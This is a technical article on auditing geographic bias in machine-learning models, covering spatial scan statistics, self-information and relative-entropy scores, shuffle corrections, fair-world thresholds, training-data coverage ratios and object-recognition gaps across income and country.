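1. Lay several grids over the map, with different cell sizes and alignments. Every cell that contains a test point is a candidate region, though the scan literature advises against cells with more than half of the points.
2. For each candidate, calculate how much better the data fit two error rates, one inside and one outside, than a single rate everywhere. This is the likelihood ratio.
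3. Keep the highest ratio on the map.
4. Shuffle the right and wrong marks among the test points and find the highest ratio again. Repeat this 999 times.
5. Calculate the p-value from the shuffles, as in the permutation test for gaps between groups.
6. If the p-value is below 0.05, list every candidate whose own ratio would pass the same test.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test points are wrong, and one candidate region has 12 errors among its 40 points. The error rate is 30% inside and 88/960 ≈ 9.2% outside. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

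(12 ln 0.30 + 28 ln 0.70 + 88 ln 0.092 + 872 ln 0.908) − (100 ln 0.10 + 900 ln 0.90) ≈ 6.5

If the auditor had chosen this region in advance, chance would produce such a value only about three times in 10,000, but the auditor picked it from thousands of candidates. If 80 of the 999 shuffles contain a region with a value of 6.5 or more, the p-value is (80 + 1)/1,000 = 0.081, which is weak evidence. Kulldorff, who developed the method, also has a version based on the normal distribution for errors measured in degrees or millimetres.

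According to Lettich and colleagues, Sacharidis and colleagues gave no rule for choosing grid sizes and did not measure how reliably their scan finds and locates bad areas. Lettich's team suggests that the finest cells should match the smallest unit that matters, with several sizes between that and the coarsest grid. In its own tests on simulated movements in a city, the team used cells ranging from 50 to 1,000 metres.

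A scan over single cells also works poorly for scattered failures. If a model fails on small islands across the Pacific, each cell may contain only one or two test points, too few to produce a high ratio. Scanning can therefore supplement the separate score for islands but can't replace it.

### Averaging over many partitions

*Fairness by "where"* (Xie et al., 2022) avoids depending on one set of borders. It divides the map in many ways, measures how much a model's performance varies between the parts of each division, and averages the results.

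Here is a small map with 16 test points, eight of them right:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Row 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Row 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Row 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Dividing the map into quarters gives accuracies of 75%, 75%, 25% and 25%, with a variance of 0.0625. Dividing it into northern and southern halves gives 75% and 25%, with the same variance. The eastern and western halves both have an accuracy of 50%, so the variance is zero, and an auditor who used only this partition would find no gap. The average variance over the three partitions is about 0.042.

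Averaging makes it harder for a developer to pick a flattering partition, but the result doesn't show where the bad area is or how large. Noisy scores from parts with few samples also inflate the variance, as they do for small countries.

### Self-information: how surprising is the pattern?

The usual measure of spatial autocorrelation is Moran's I, which compares each value with those nearby:

I = (N / Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

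Here xᵢ is the value at point i, x̄ is the average over all N points, and wᵢⱼ is the weight for a pair of points, such as 1 for close neighbours and 0 for all others. A random arrangement gives a Moran's I of about −1/(N − 1). Wu and colleagues warn that Moran's I can help decide whether one model's errors cluster, but not which of two models' errors cluster more, because its scale depends on how much the values vary in each case.

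Their *TorchSpatial* framework instead uses spatial self-information, the negative logarithm of the probability that a random arrangement would produce the observed pattern. A less likely pattern gets a higher score. The program calculates it as follows:

1. Take a test point that the model got wrong and collect its neighbours, for example within 100 km.
2. Add evenly spaced background points to represent places without data. Wu and colleagues recommend four to eight times as many as there are test points.
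3. Give right answers a value of 1, wrong answers −1 and background points 0.
4. Compare each point with its four nearest neighbours and calculate the self-information of the pattern.
5. Repeat this for every wrong test point and average the scores.

Wu and colleagues call this the marked score. The unmarked score assigns every test point a value of 1, whether the model was right or wrong, so it measures the clustering of the data, a form of coverage bias.

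The program approximates the probability with a normal distribution. A pattern z standard deviations from the random average scores roughly z²/2, so a score of 200 corresponds to about 20 standard deviations. The approximation isn't reliable that far from the average, so high scores are more useful for ranking models than for estimating probabilities.

Wu and colleagues added 15 location encoders to image classifiers. On iNat2018, a set of species photographs from iNaturalist, the image classifier alone had a marked score of 13.4. Fourteen of the encoders raised it to between 15.3 and 25.0, and only the simplest, which divides the map into tiles, lowered it. On population density, whose test locations were spread evenly over the globe, the score was 2.5 without an encoder and 1.9 to 2.8 with one. Wu and colleagues concluded that location encoders make geographic bias worse when the data are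 unevenly spread.

### Relative entropy: does each part resemble the whole?

*GEOBS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added three scores that compare parts of a neighbourhood with the whole. One uses square cells. Another uses rings around the centre to check whether accuracy changes with distance, and the third uses wedge-shaped sectors to check whether it depends on direction.

All three scores use relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

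score = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · D(h‖hₖ), where D(h‖hₖ) = Σⱼ h(j) · ln(h(j) / hₖ(j))

In this formula, n is the number of test points in the neighbourhood and nₖ is the number in part k. The sum over j covers the two possible results, right and wrong. h(j) is the share of points with result j in the whole neighbourhood, and hₖ(j) is the share in part k.

In the 16-point map, half of all answers are right. The north-western quarter has three right answers and one wrong, so

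D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ −0.203 + 0.347 = 0.144

The north-eastern quarter has the same shares. In the southern quarters the shares of right and wrong are reversed, which also gives 0.144. Each quarter has a weight of 4/16, so the total is

4 × (4/16) × 0.144 = 0.144

If the map is split into eastern and western halves, each half has the same shares as the whole map, so the score is zero. Like the partition score, the result depends on how the map is divided.

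Chance could easily produce the pattern in this example. If someone randomly shuffled the eight right and eight wrong answers, the northern and southern halves would differ by at least this much in about 13% of the arrangements. Small cells make such accidents more common. With one location encoder on iNat2018, Wang and colleagues got a score of 1.69 with cells about 160 km wide and 2.70 with cells about 32 km wide. Some of that rise could be real local clustering, but the raw score alone isn't enough to distinguish it from chance.

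The formula also fails if a cell has no right answers or no wrong ones, because it then divides by zero and the score becomes infinite. Adding 0.5 to both counts in each cell prevents this. Wang and colleagues instead leave out neighbourhoods where the answers are all right or all wrong. This can exclude the worst places, where the model is never right, so an auditor should list them separately.

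### When the measures conflict

Wang and colleagues calculated all these scores for the same models. On iNat2018, they compared an image classifier with the same classifier plus Space2Vec, an encoder made of sine and cosine waves:

| | Image only | With Space2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 73.5% |
| Self-information (marked) | 171 | 255 |
| Relative entropy, square cells | 2.12 | 1.67 |
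| Relative entropy, rings | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| Relative entropy, sectors | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Partition score | 21.8 | 18.9 |

A higher score means more bias in every row except accuracy. The encoder made the bias much worse as measured by self-information, but all the other scores fell. A developer could support the claim that the encoder increased bias, or the claim that it reduced bias, by choosing which score to publish.

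A different problem arose when models had to identify land use in satellite images, because the less accurate model appeared less biased on every score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a now outdated general-purpose language model, was right on only 5.7% of the images, while CROMA, a model built for satellite images, was right on 52.7% after fine-tuning. But GPT-4o's self-information was 64, compared with 448 for CROMA, and its relative entropy with square cells was 3.8, compared with 61.5.

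A model that fails almost everywhere can't do much worse in one place than in another. The variance of right and wrong answers is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, which gives 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.249 for CROMA. A low bias score can therefore be a sign that the model fails everywhere, just as a small gap between countries can mean that it does badly in all of them.

SatMAE, another satellite-image model, got a low score without having low accuracy. It was right on 64.8% of the same images and had a self-information of only 16. It was more accurate than CROMA and its errors clustered far less, so it is clearly the better choice of the two.

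### Subtracting the score of shuffled errors

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, introduced a correction that allows a fairer comparison between models of different accuracy. They calculate a model's score, shuffle its right and wrong answers among the test points, calculate the score again, and subtract:

corrected score = score of the real errors − score of the shuffled errors

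Shuffling keeps the accuracy the same but removes any clustering. The corrected score is therefore zero on average when errors are randomly scattered, whatever the accuracy.

Wu and colleagues had already defined their marked score as a difference from randomly placed errors. But the step-by-step procedure in their appendix and the algorithm in *GEOBS* both leave out the subtraction.

The correction changes the result for Space2Vec. In the table, the score of the shuffled errors is the raw score minus the corrected one:

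| Test | Accuracy | Raw self-information | Shuffled errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNat2018, image only | 60.2% | 30.1 | 6.8 | 23.3 |
| iNat2018, with Space2Vec | 73.5% | 69.8 | 41.4 | 28.4 |
| iNat2017, image only | 63.3% | 53.1 | 13.0 | 40.1 |
| iNat2017, with Space2Vec | 68.3% | 89.1 | 35.2 | 53.9 |

The raw scores differ from those in *GEOBS* because the neighbourhoods and other settings are different. On iNat2018, the raw score rose by 39.7, but it also rose by 34.6 when the errors were placed at random. This is because, as accuracy rises above 50%, more neighbouring points share the value 1 and stand out together from the background points, wherever the errors are. Only the remaining 5.1 is evidence that errors became more clustered. On the older iNat2017 photographs, 13.8 of the 36.0 rise remained after the same correction. The results therefore still support the claim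 that location encoders increase bias on these datasets, but the increase is much smaller than in the raw scores.

Wongso and colleagues also fixed three mistakes in the relative-entropy code of *GEOBS*. One confused positions in a list of neighbours with positions in the whole dataset, so some cells may have contained the wrong test points. With the new code and somewhat different settings, the raw relative entropy on iNat2018 was 0.016 without Space2Vec and 0.017 with it, and the corrected score was 0.007 in both cases. The fall from 2.12 to 1.67 disappeared. Anyone who relies on the published relative-entropy figures from *GEOBS* should recalculate them.

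Wongso and colleagues found that models that are wrong almost everywhere get a high raw self-information, but GPT-4o got a low one in *GEOBS*. As described in *GEOBS*, wrong answers get a value of 0, the same as background points, whereas *TorchSpatial* gives them −1. This difference may partly explain the discrepancy, and it means that raw scores from different programs are not comparable.

### Clustering in newer models

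Wongso and colleagues used the correction in GeoDecisions, a benchmark in which models also rate places. It tests decision models, which are language models adapted to output a probability for each possible label instead of writing text. The classification tasks use everyday photographs mostly from the United States (YFCC), satellite images (fMoW) and the two sets of species photographs.

The four decision models with public weights performed poorly from coordinates alone, with accuracy of at most 6.8% on everyday photographs and 4.4% on satellite images. Adding coordinates to the image raised accuracy by 5.4–7.0 percentage points on species photographs but hardly at all on the other two sets.

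The team then gave the location to Space2Vec, which gives a probability for each label at that place. They multiplied these probabilities by those the decision model gave from the image alone. This raised accuracy by 25–27 percentage points on iNat2018, 13–14 on iNat2017 and 4–6 on satellite images, without further training.

The corrected self-information scores were as follows:

| Dataset | Conventional classifier, image only | With Space2Vec | Decision models, image only | With Space2Vec |
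|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.5–28.2 | 21.6–26.6 |
| Satellite images | 333 | 331 | 354–370 | 354–373 |
| iNat2017 | 40.1 | 53.9 | 16.2–30.3 | 12.5–17.2 |
| iNat2018 | 23.3 | 28.4 | 34.2–53.9 | 6.3–7.3 |

On everyday photographs, the decision models were right 63–64% of the time, compared with 50% for the conventional classifier, but their errors were three to five times as clustered by this score. The language models they were adapted from had clustering scores of 15.4 and 17.1, so much of the clustering was probably there before the adaptation.

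On iNat2018, Space2Vec made the decision models' errors much less clustered but the conventional classifier's slightly more clustered. This comparison is imperfect because the decision models chose from 20 species that the conventional classifier had shortlisted for each photograph. The right species was missing from 8% of the shortlists, so the conventional classifier caused some of the decision models' errors.

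The two measures can disagree even after both are corrected. On iNat2018 without location data, all four decision models had higher corrected self-information than the conventional classifier, but none had higher corrected relative entropy. For example, pplx-decider had corrected self-information of 34.2, compared with 23.3 for the classifier, and corrected relative entropy of 0.003, compared with 0.007. Self-information compares each point with its four nearest neighbours, while relative entropy compares cells 60 km wide, so the two can respond to clustering at different distances.

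Wongso and colleagues shuffled the answers only once. An auditor who shuffled them 999 times would also learn how much the score varies from shuffle to shuffle, and whether a difference such as 28.4 against 23.3 is larger than chance would likely produce.

### Declaring in advance what a fair map may look like

Scans and the shuffle correction both compare a model's real errors with randomly scattered ones. But errors also cluster in places that are simply harder to predict, such as intricate coastlines or, for a species classifier, regions with many similar species. With enough test points, these comparisons will detect such clusters in almost any model.

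Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, propose that the auditor declare beforehand how much spatial variation a fair system may show. Their protocol is for decisions about people, such as which loan applications to refuse:

1. The regulator, with experts and affected people, declares which features make two applicants comparable.
2. The regulator declares a "fair world", including the scale of regional differences that count as legitimate.
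3. The auditor maps where the protected group lives and how the applicants' features vary by place, without looking at the decisions.
4. The auditor compares similar applicants from different areas. The disparity score rises when the one from the area with more protected-group residents gets the worse decision.
5. The auditor simulates decisions from the fair world, fitted to this city, and checks how often they produce a disparity as large as the real one.
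6. The auditor reports the result together with the declarations.

In the fair world, the probability p of a bad decision depends on the applicant's features and a smooth surface over the city:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + effect of features + smooth surface

The surface is a sum of bumps centred on a grid of r × r points. With r = 2, it can only rise or fall gradually across the whole city. A higher r lets it vary between smaller districts. If r is too low, the audit flags harmless regional differences as discrimination. If r is too high, the surface can fit the discrimination itself, and the audit misses it.

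Jafta and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated cities of 800 people. All the cities had harmless clustering of bad decisions, and some also had real discrimination. In this part of the study, the auditor knew the true features and the true map of the protected group:

| Fair world | Fair cities wrongly flagged | Unfair cities detected |
|---|---|---|
| No regional variation | 15.9% | 64.6% |
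| r = 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| r = 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| r = 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| r = 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| r = 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% |

The target false-alarm rate was 5%, so r = 3 was the best choice here, but it won't always be. In a second set of simulations, the false-alarm rate at r = 3 rose from 5.0% with 400 people to 10.2% with 1,600, because a larger sample reveals smaller mismatches between the surface and the harmless pattern.

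A threshold from one city can also fail in another. Even a fair system has a disparity score above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where. In a more realistic test, where the auditor had to estimate the features and the protected group's geography, Jafta and colleagues set a threshold in cities without harmless clustering and applied it to cities with it. They picked two cities to illustrate the result:

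| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| The city's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |

The borrowed threshold misclassifies both cities, and using each city's own threshold corrects both errors. Across all the fair cities in this test, calibrating each city separately cut the false alarm rate from 9.2% to 3.4%, but it also lowered the detection rate for unfair cities from 27.4% to 22.4%. Because the audit misses more than three quarters of unfair cities, a result with no flags is weak evidence of fairness.

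The protocol works with other disparity scores, so an auditor could adapt it to a map of model errors. For a land-or-sea model, the fair world might let the error rate depend on distance from the shore and on a surface that varies only over thousands of kilometres. The auditor would fit this fair world to the errors, simulate 999 error maps from it, and use them in a scan in place of the shuffled maps. The scan would then flag a region only if the model did worse there than the region's coastline and broad location explain. Jafta and colleagues did not test this adaptation, so the auditor should first check the false-alarm rate on simulated maps.

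The declared scale needs a justification that others can challenge. If the surface can vary over 3,000 km, it can absorb a failure across all of West Africa, and the scan will not flag it. Jafta and colleagues recommend recording the choice of scale before anyone examines the outcomes, and also publishing the results for a slightly coarser and a slightly finer surface. If the flagged region disappears with the finer surface, the finding depends on whether readers accept regional differences at that scale as legitimate.

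## Checking which places the training data cover

When a scan finds a cluster of errors, the cause may be that the training data contained few samples from that area. An auditor can count the samples from each area, even before anyone trains a model. The counts show coverage bias, but it takes an experiment to find out whether that bias causes a geographic performance gap.

### Counts, targets and ratios

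After removing duplicates, the auditor assigns each sample to a country or other stratum and counts the samples in each. The next step is to choose a target distribution, the share of the data that each place ought to have, and compare the two shares:

coverage ratio = share of samples / target share

A place with a ratio of 1 meets its target, and one with a ratio of 0.1 has a tenth of the samples it should have.

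Wang and colleagues point out that any geographic bias score depends on a chosen reference pattern. That pattern could be an equal share of the data for every country, or a share in proportion to population or area. A dataset can therefore be balanced by area but very unbalanced by population.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) instead compared each country's share of the pictures of eight kinds of object in Re-LAION, a huge set of captioned web images, with its estimated share of the actual objects. They called a country underrepresented if the ratio of the first share to the second was below about 0.67 and overrepresented if it was above 1.5. On average, 34% of countries were underrepresented and 32% overrepresented. The share of countries underrepresented was 48% for houses and 14% for jewellery.

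### A worked example with animal records

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) combines species sightings and museum records from around the world. Its country reports from January 2025 include *Activity report United States of America* (2025), *Activity report India* (2025), *Activity report Nigeria* (2025), *Activity report Niger* (2025) and GBIF's (2025) report on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The ratios below treat these five countries as the whole dataset and use rounded figures for population and area:

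| Country | Animal records | Per 1,000 people | Per km² | Ratio by population | Ratio by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,041,957,564 | 3,065 | 106 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| India | 49,952,652 | 34 | 15 | 0.068 | 0.25 |
| Nigeria | 872,945 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| DR Congo | 614,430 | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.0042 |
| Niger | 37,618 | 1.4 | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 0.00048 |

For example, India has 4.6% of the records and 67% of the people, so its ratio by population is 0.046 / 0.67 ≈ 0.068.

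Countries rank differently depending on whether coverage is measured against population or area. DR Congo has better coverage than Nigeria per person but worse coverage per square kilometre. The choice also changes the size of the imbalance. The United States has 95% of the records, 16% of the people and 56% of the area, so other countries would have to supply 84% of the records to match population but only 44% to match area.

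The auditor should count only the kind of sample that the model will use. Birds make up 93% of the American animal records, and one birdwatching dataset, eBird, supplies 90%. A model of insects could learn from only 27 million of the billion American animal records. The imbalance between countries also varies by group of species. The United States has about 1,700 times as many animal records as DR Congo, but only 67 times as many plant records.

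Duplicates can also distort the counts. *Investigating the Spatial Biases and Temporal Trends in Insect Pollinator Occurrence Data* found that 81% of GBIF's bee records and 77% of its hoverfly records were duplicates.

### Photographs

In an early audit, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, examined two image collections that developers often used to train classifiers. They estimated the country of each photograph from its web address and surrounding text, where they could:

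| | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Total images | 9 million | 14 million |
| Share from the United States | 32% | 45% |
| Share from China | 1% | 1% |
| Share from India | 2% | 2.1% |

The shares refer to images with a known country. The United States had about 4% of the world's population at the time and India about 18%, so the ratio of image share to population share in Open Images was roughly 7 for the United States and 0.1 for India.

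Newer models learn from far larger collections of web images with captions. Basu and colleagues audited three such collections, Re-LAION, DataComp1B and CC12M. They gathered up to a million English captions for each of 20 everyday things, such as houses, roads and flags. A language model picked out any place name, and a program looked up similar names in a geographic database. The language model then used the matches to choose a country. On 5,000 captions the team had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries it assigned were correct, and it found 93% of the countries it should have. A separate classifier removed images that did not show the object.

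The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the images with a known country. Africa had 3.8%, about a fifth of its share of the world's population, and South America had 1.8%, about a third of its share.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, audited five collections, including DataComp1B and CC12M, with a simpler method. They searched captions for 3,413 names of countries, nationalities and cities. The top three countries had only 27–38% of the located captions. The method probably explains some of the difference. Their list had 294 city entries and no separate category for American states, while Basu and colleagues' language model could assign any American town or state to the United States.

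The most surprising result is that Iceland came first in CC12M, with 10.24% against 9.99% for the United States. The published shares of the top five countries are all consistent with a sample of 1,211 captions with identified locations, of which 124 would be from Iceland and 121 from the United States. If that was the sample size, Iceland led by only three captions in a sample from a collection of 12 million images. Coverage audits need to report sample sizes and confidence intervals, as error audits do.

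In both studies, a country's share of the captions closely followed the size of its economy, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.78. Nayeem and Rafiei excluded countries with fewer than a million people from this calculation, which leaves out Iceland and most small island states. Their correlation is therefore of little use for judging the places where coverage is hardest to predict.

Coverage also depends on the language of the captions. In Spanish captions from Re-LAION, South America's share rose to 26%, although Europe's was still larger, at 41%. A developer could therefore improve coverage of some regions by including more languages.

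A country can have many images in a dataset but little variety among them. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. A hundred identical images score 1, and a hundred completely different ones score 100. Countries with more images in Re-LAION tended to have more varied ones, but the average rank correlation between count and variety was only 0.54. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because so many of Norway's images showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

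### Species records

Volunteers supply much of the data for species models, so coverage depends on where they live and travel. When iNaturalist reached 200 million observations, 114 million were from North America and just under half were from the United States. Adding a second platform may not help the places with the least data. *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* (Mason, Mesaglio and colleagues, 2025) reports that 97% of the records on Observation.org, another large platform, come from Europe.

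Counts per person can rank countries differently from total counts. According to an older table in the iNaturalist forum thread *We have another millionaire! (only verifiable observations)*, Canada had 117 observations per 1,000 people, the United States 95, Australia 82 and Mexico 22. In total, the United States had seven times as many observations as Canada.

Coverage can also depend on very few people. *Global impact of the COVID-19 lockdown on biodiversity data collection* found that eBird supplies the vast majority of GBIF records in many developing countries. During the lockdowns, records fell sharply in countries such as Benin, Cameroon and Fiji, even though people there went outdoors only moderately less. The likely reason is that fewer eBird users were active. An auditor should therefore count records by year as well as by place.

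Researchers disagree about why some countries have so many more records. In *Effective Data Collection Approaches for Citizen Science in Biodiversity Research*, Kozak, Erkinaro and colleagues (2026) found that, across countries, the number of iNaturalist observations correlated strongly with the number of species (above 0.7), but not with income per person, schooling or population (below 0.5). They conclude that a country's natural richness matters more than its development. I don't think the correlations settle this, because large countries tend to have more species and more room for observers, and the study looked at one factor at a time. Low correlations with income also don't mean that coverage is even, as the figures for DR Congo show.

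Museum collections can fill some of the gaps. For insects in sub-Saharan Africa, only 5% of grid cells had enough GBIF records to estimate how complete the species list was, according to *Mobilisation of Data From Natural History Collections Can Increase the Quality*. Adding more museum records made the coverage much more even but did not remove the bias. GBIF's own records were concentrated in the south and east and covered warmer and rarer climates poorly. This suggests counting samples by climate as well as by country.

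Maps of records, like maps of error, need to account for cell area. *What 'unexplored' means* counted 40.9 million museum records in cells of one degree by one degree. A cell at 60° latitude has about half the area of one at the equator, so equal counts mean about twice as many records per square kilometre there.

### Satellite images and ground labels

Satellites photograph nearly all land, so a developer can easily spread images evenly, as SatCLIP did. Labels describing what is on the ground are much harder to spread evenly, so for satellite data the auditor should count labels instead of images.

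All the crop labels that Zaytar and colleagues used in Kenya came from along roads. A count per country would not show this, so it is useful to group the labels by distance to the nearest road.

Measuring stations also cluster within countries. Half of the German nitrogen dioxide stations in Brenning and Suesse's study are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. The coverage ratio by area is 0.50 / 0.02 = 25 for those places and 0.50 / 0.98 ≈ 0.5 for the rest of Germany. A national count would not reveal this clustering. Weather stations are also unevenly spread between countries, with fewer good ones in the Global South.

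Satellite-derived building labels can miss whole settlements, such as those under the tree canopy in the Amazon. Tests may also cover only a few places. Rao and colleagues tested predictions of building density in South Florida, Dhaka, Mexico City and Maharashtra, so their results provide no direct evidence about African cities.

### Samples without a location

Many samples have no location, so a count by place leaves them out. In the three collections that Basu and colleagues audited, 55–58% of captions named no place. The share varied greatly by subject. In Re-LAION, it was 83% for kitchens, 20% for flags and 13% for islands. The located images therefore overrepresent flags and islands and underrepresent kitchens.

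People may also omit locations more often in some countries than in others. An American who photographs a local street may see no need to write "United States", while a tourist in Kenya probably names the country. If so, the counts understate America's share. They could also overstate it, for instance if American estate agents routinely include the town.

The auditor can calculate how much difference the missing locations could make. Let c be the share of samples with a location, and s a country's share of those samples. The country's true share of the whole dataset is then between

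c · s and c · s + (1 − c)

Shankar and colleagues found a country for about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images photographs, so c ≈ 0.22. With s = 0.32 for the United States, the true US share could be anywhere from 7% to 85%. The extremes are very unlikely, since they require that none or all of the unlocated photographs be American, but they show how much the published 32% depends on those photographs being similar to the located ones. *A curated and integrated dataset for exploring global bee-plant interactions* has coordinates for 80% of its 981,982 records, so the range for any country's share is only 20 percentage points wide.

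To narrow the range, the auditor can take a random sample of the unlocated items and find their locations by other means. For photographs, this may require getting the original files or contacting contributors. Basu and colleagues tested two tools that infer a location from the image alone. The better one, GeoCLIP, found the right country for only 20% of images of kitchens and 60% of images of hills. Models that use both image and caption did better, but they are little help when the caption doesn't mention a place.

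Matching names can also create false locations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts a caption toward a country if the caption contains every word of the country's name, in any order. A caption about "united workers in several states" would therefore count toward the United States.

### Does coverage explain performance?

Shankar and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet and Open Images. For the tests, people in Hyderabad searched the web for pictures from communities they identified with. The ImageNet classifier tended to mistake Indian bridegrooms for chain mail, a kind of armour. The Open Images classifier recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan, but it performed similarly across countries for some other categories.

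This fits the explanation that poor coverage caused the errors, but it isn't proof, because the study did not change the training data. The test images could also have been harder for other reasons, such as unusual angles or poor lighting. An experiment can separate these explanations:

1. Train a model on the original data and score each stratum.
2. Add samples from the badly served region and train it again.
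3. As a control, add the same number of samples from elsewhere to the original data and train a third model.
4. Repeat all three with several random draws, keeping the test sets fixed.

Suppose the original model is wrong on 30% of photographs from East Africa and 15% of those from Europe. Adding 5,000 East African photographs to the training data lowers the East African error to 24%, while adding 5,000 European ones instead lowers the East African error to 28%. Two of the six points of improvement would then have come from having more photographs of any kind, and the other four from having East African ones. If the European error stays at 15% when the East African photographs are added, the gap between the regions falls from 15 points to 9, so coverage explains part of the gap.

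Removing training data can also show whether local coverage matters. It did for Ploton and colleagues' forest biomass model, which explained far less of the variation when they removed the training data around each test cell.

In other tasks, a model can do well without local training data. Basu and colleagues trained 20 small classifiers, each to detect one thing in images, such as a house or a road. They kept images from China, Chile, New Zealand, the Philippines and Spain out of the training data. The average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.88 both for countries in the training data and for the five excluded ones. Individual classifiers scored between 0.18 lower (toilets) and 0.10 higher (living rooms) for the excluded countries, but each had only about 100 test images.

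The classifiers may have succeeded partly because they used features from CLIP, a model already trained on a huge number of web images, probably including many from the five countries. The experiment therefore shows only that the last training step needed no local labels, and local data may still be necessary in earlier training.

The same study also evaluates *GeoDE* (2023), an earlier crowdsourced image set designed to cover many parts of the world. For houses and cars, classifiers trained on *GeoDE* did worse on web images than those trained on web images from a similarly wide range of regions. For houses, the *GeoDE* classifiers scored 0.77 and the web-trained ones 0.85 in countries included in the web training data. In the excluded countries, the scores were 0.88 and 0.92, respectively. For flags, the *GeoDE* classifiers did as well or slightly better. Geographic coverage may therefore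 be of limited help if the training images differ in other ways from the images the model will be used on.

More local data does not always close a gap. In Cai and Balestriero's land-or-sea audit, six times as much training data barely lowered the loss on islands. The encoding was too coarse for small islands, which is why Rao and colleagues add detail within a chosen region. In weather forecasting, the benefit of extra observations from West Africa disappeared within a day. When a gap persists despite better coverage, the auditor should look at the model, the quality of the labels and how inherently difficult the place is to predict.

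### Balancing by country, by population or by need

Giving every country an equal share of the data keeps small countries from being underrepresented. But with a million images and 195 countries, India and Tuvalu would each get about 5,100, although India has far more people, landscapes and languages. The result would also depend on where borders are drawn, as country-level scores do.

Balancing by population treats people equally, but places with few people get little data. Nor is it the best way to minimise the average error per person. Suppose region A has 90% of the people and region B has 10%, data from one region do not help in the other, and the error in a region with n samples is 100/√n °C. A developer who can afford 10,000 samples has these options:

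| Rule | Samples in A | Samples in B | Error in A | Error in B | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.05 °C | 3.16 °C | 1.26 °C |
| Lowest average error | 8,120 | 1,880 | 1.11 °C | 2.31 °C | 1.23 °C |
| Equal shares | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.41 °C | 1.41 °C | 1.41 °C |

The average error is lowest when B's share of the samples is almost twice its share of the population, because an extra sample reduces error more where there are few. In this model, the best number of samples is proportional to population to the power of 2/3. Equal shares remove the gap but raise the error for 90% of the people.

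Balancing by need means collecting data where errors are large and do the most harm. If B were twice as hard to predict, so that its error was 200/√n °C, equalizing the errors would take four times as many samples in B as in A. The developer needs a good test set in every region before deciding where to collect training data, and people may disagree about which harms matter most.

Basu and colleagues' target, the real distribution of objects, is attractive for a general image collection but can leave poor regions with little data. A country with few cars would get few car pictures, even if a road-safety agency there needed a reliable car detector.

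Shankar and colleagues argue that a dataset can suit its original purpose but cause problems when developers use it for something else. This is a good reason to choose the target according to who will use the model, but few datasets make that easy. Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 16 text and image datasets. All 16 had detailed records of where the material came from, but none specified the intended users or settings in a form that others could check. Only five provided source or geographic metadata that an auditor could inspect.

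## Testing models that read images and text

Models trained on large image and text collections may never receive coordinates. An image classifier might get only a photograph of a kitchen, and a chatbot only the name of a town. Location can still affect the result, because kitchens differ between countries and some towns rarely appear in text. The auditor therefore has to know where each test item comes from.

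Some of these tasks have correct answers, so an auditor can look for a geographic performance gap. Others have none and can only show output bias:

| Task | Correct answer | What the audit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | The household's own label | Performance gap |
| Locate a photograph | Its recorded position | Performance gap |
| Recall a statistic about a country | An official figure | Performance gap |
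| Generate a video of a named landmark | A real photograph | Performance gap |
| Generate a picture of a house in a named country | None | Output bias |
| Rate the people who live in a place | None | Output bias |

### Household objects

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data. They used 117 kinds of object from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Dollar Street records each household's country and its monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. A system was counted as correct if human judges accepted any of its five best guesses.

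Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. (The paper's introduction reverses this, giving poor households the lower error rate.) Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The evidence for the country result is weaker than for the income result, because the 264 homes are spread over 54 countries, about five per country, and photographs from one home share the same rooms and lighting.

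Those services date from February 2019, but later models had a similar problem. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, found that CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. This doesn't show that the gap had grown since 2019, because CLIP chose from a list of Dollar Street labels, while the older services weren't limited to that list. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) reports that models that scored better on standard tests had wider gaps between regions on Dollar Street.

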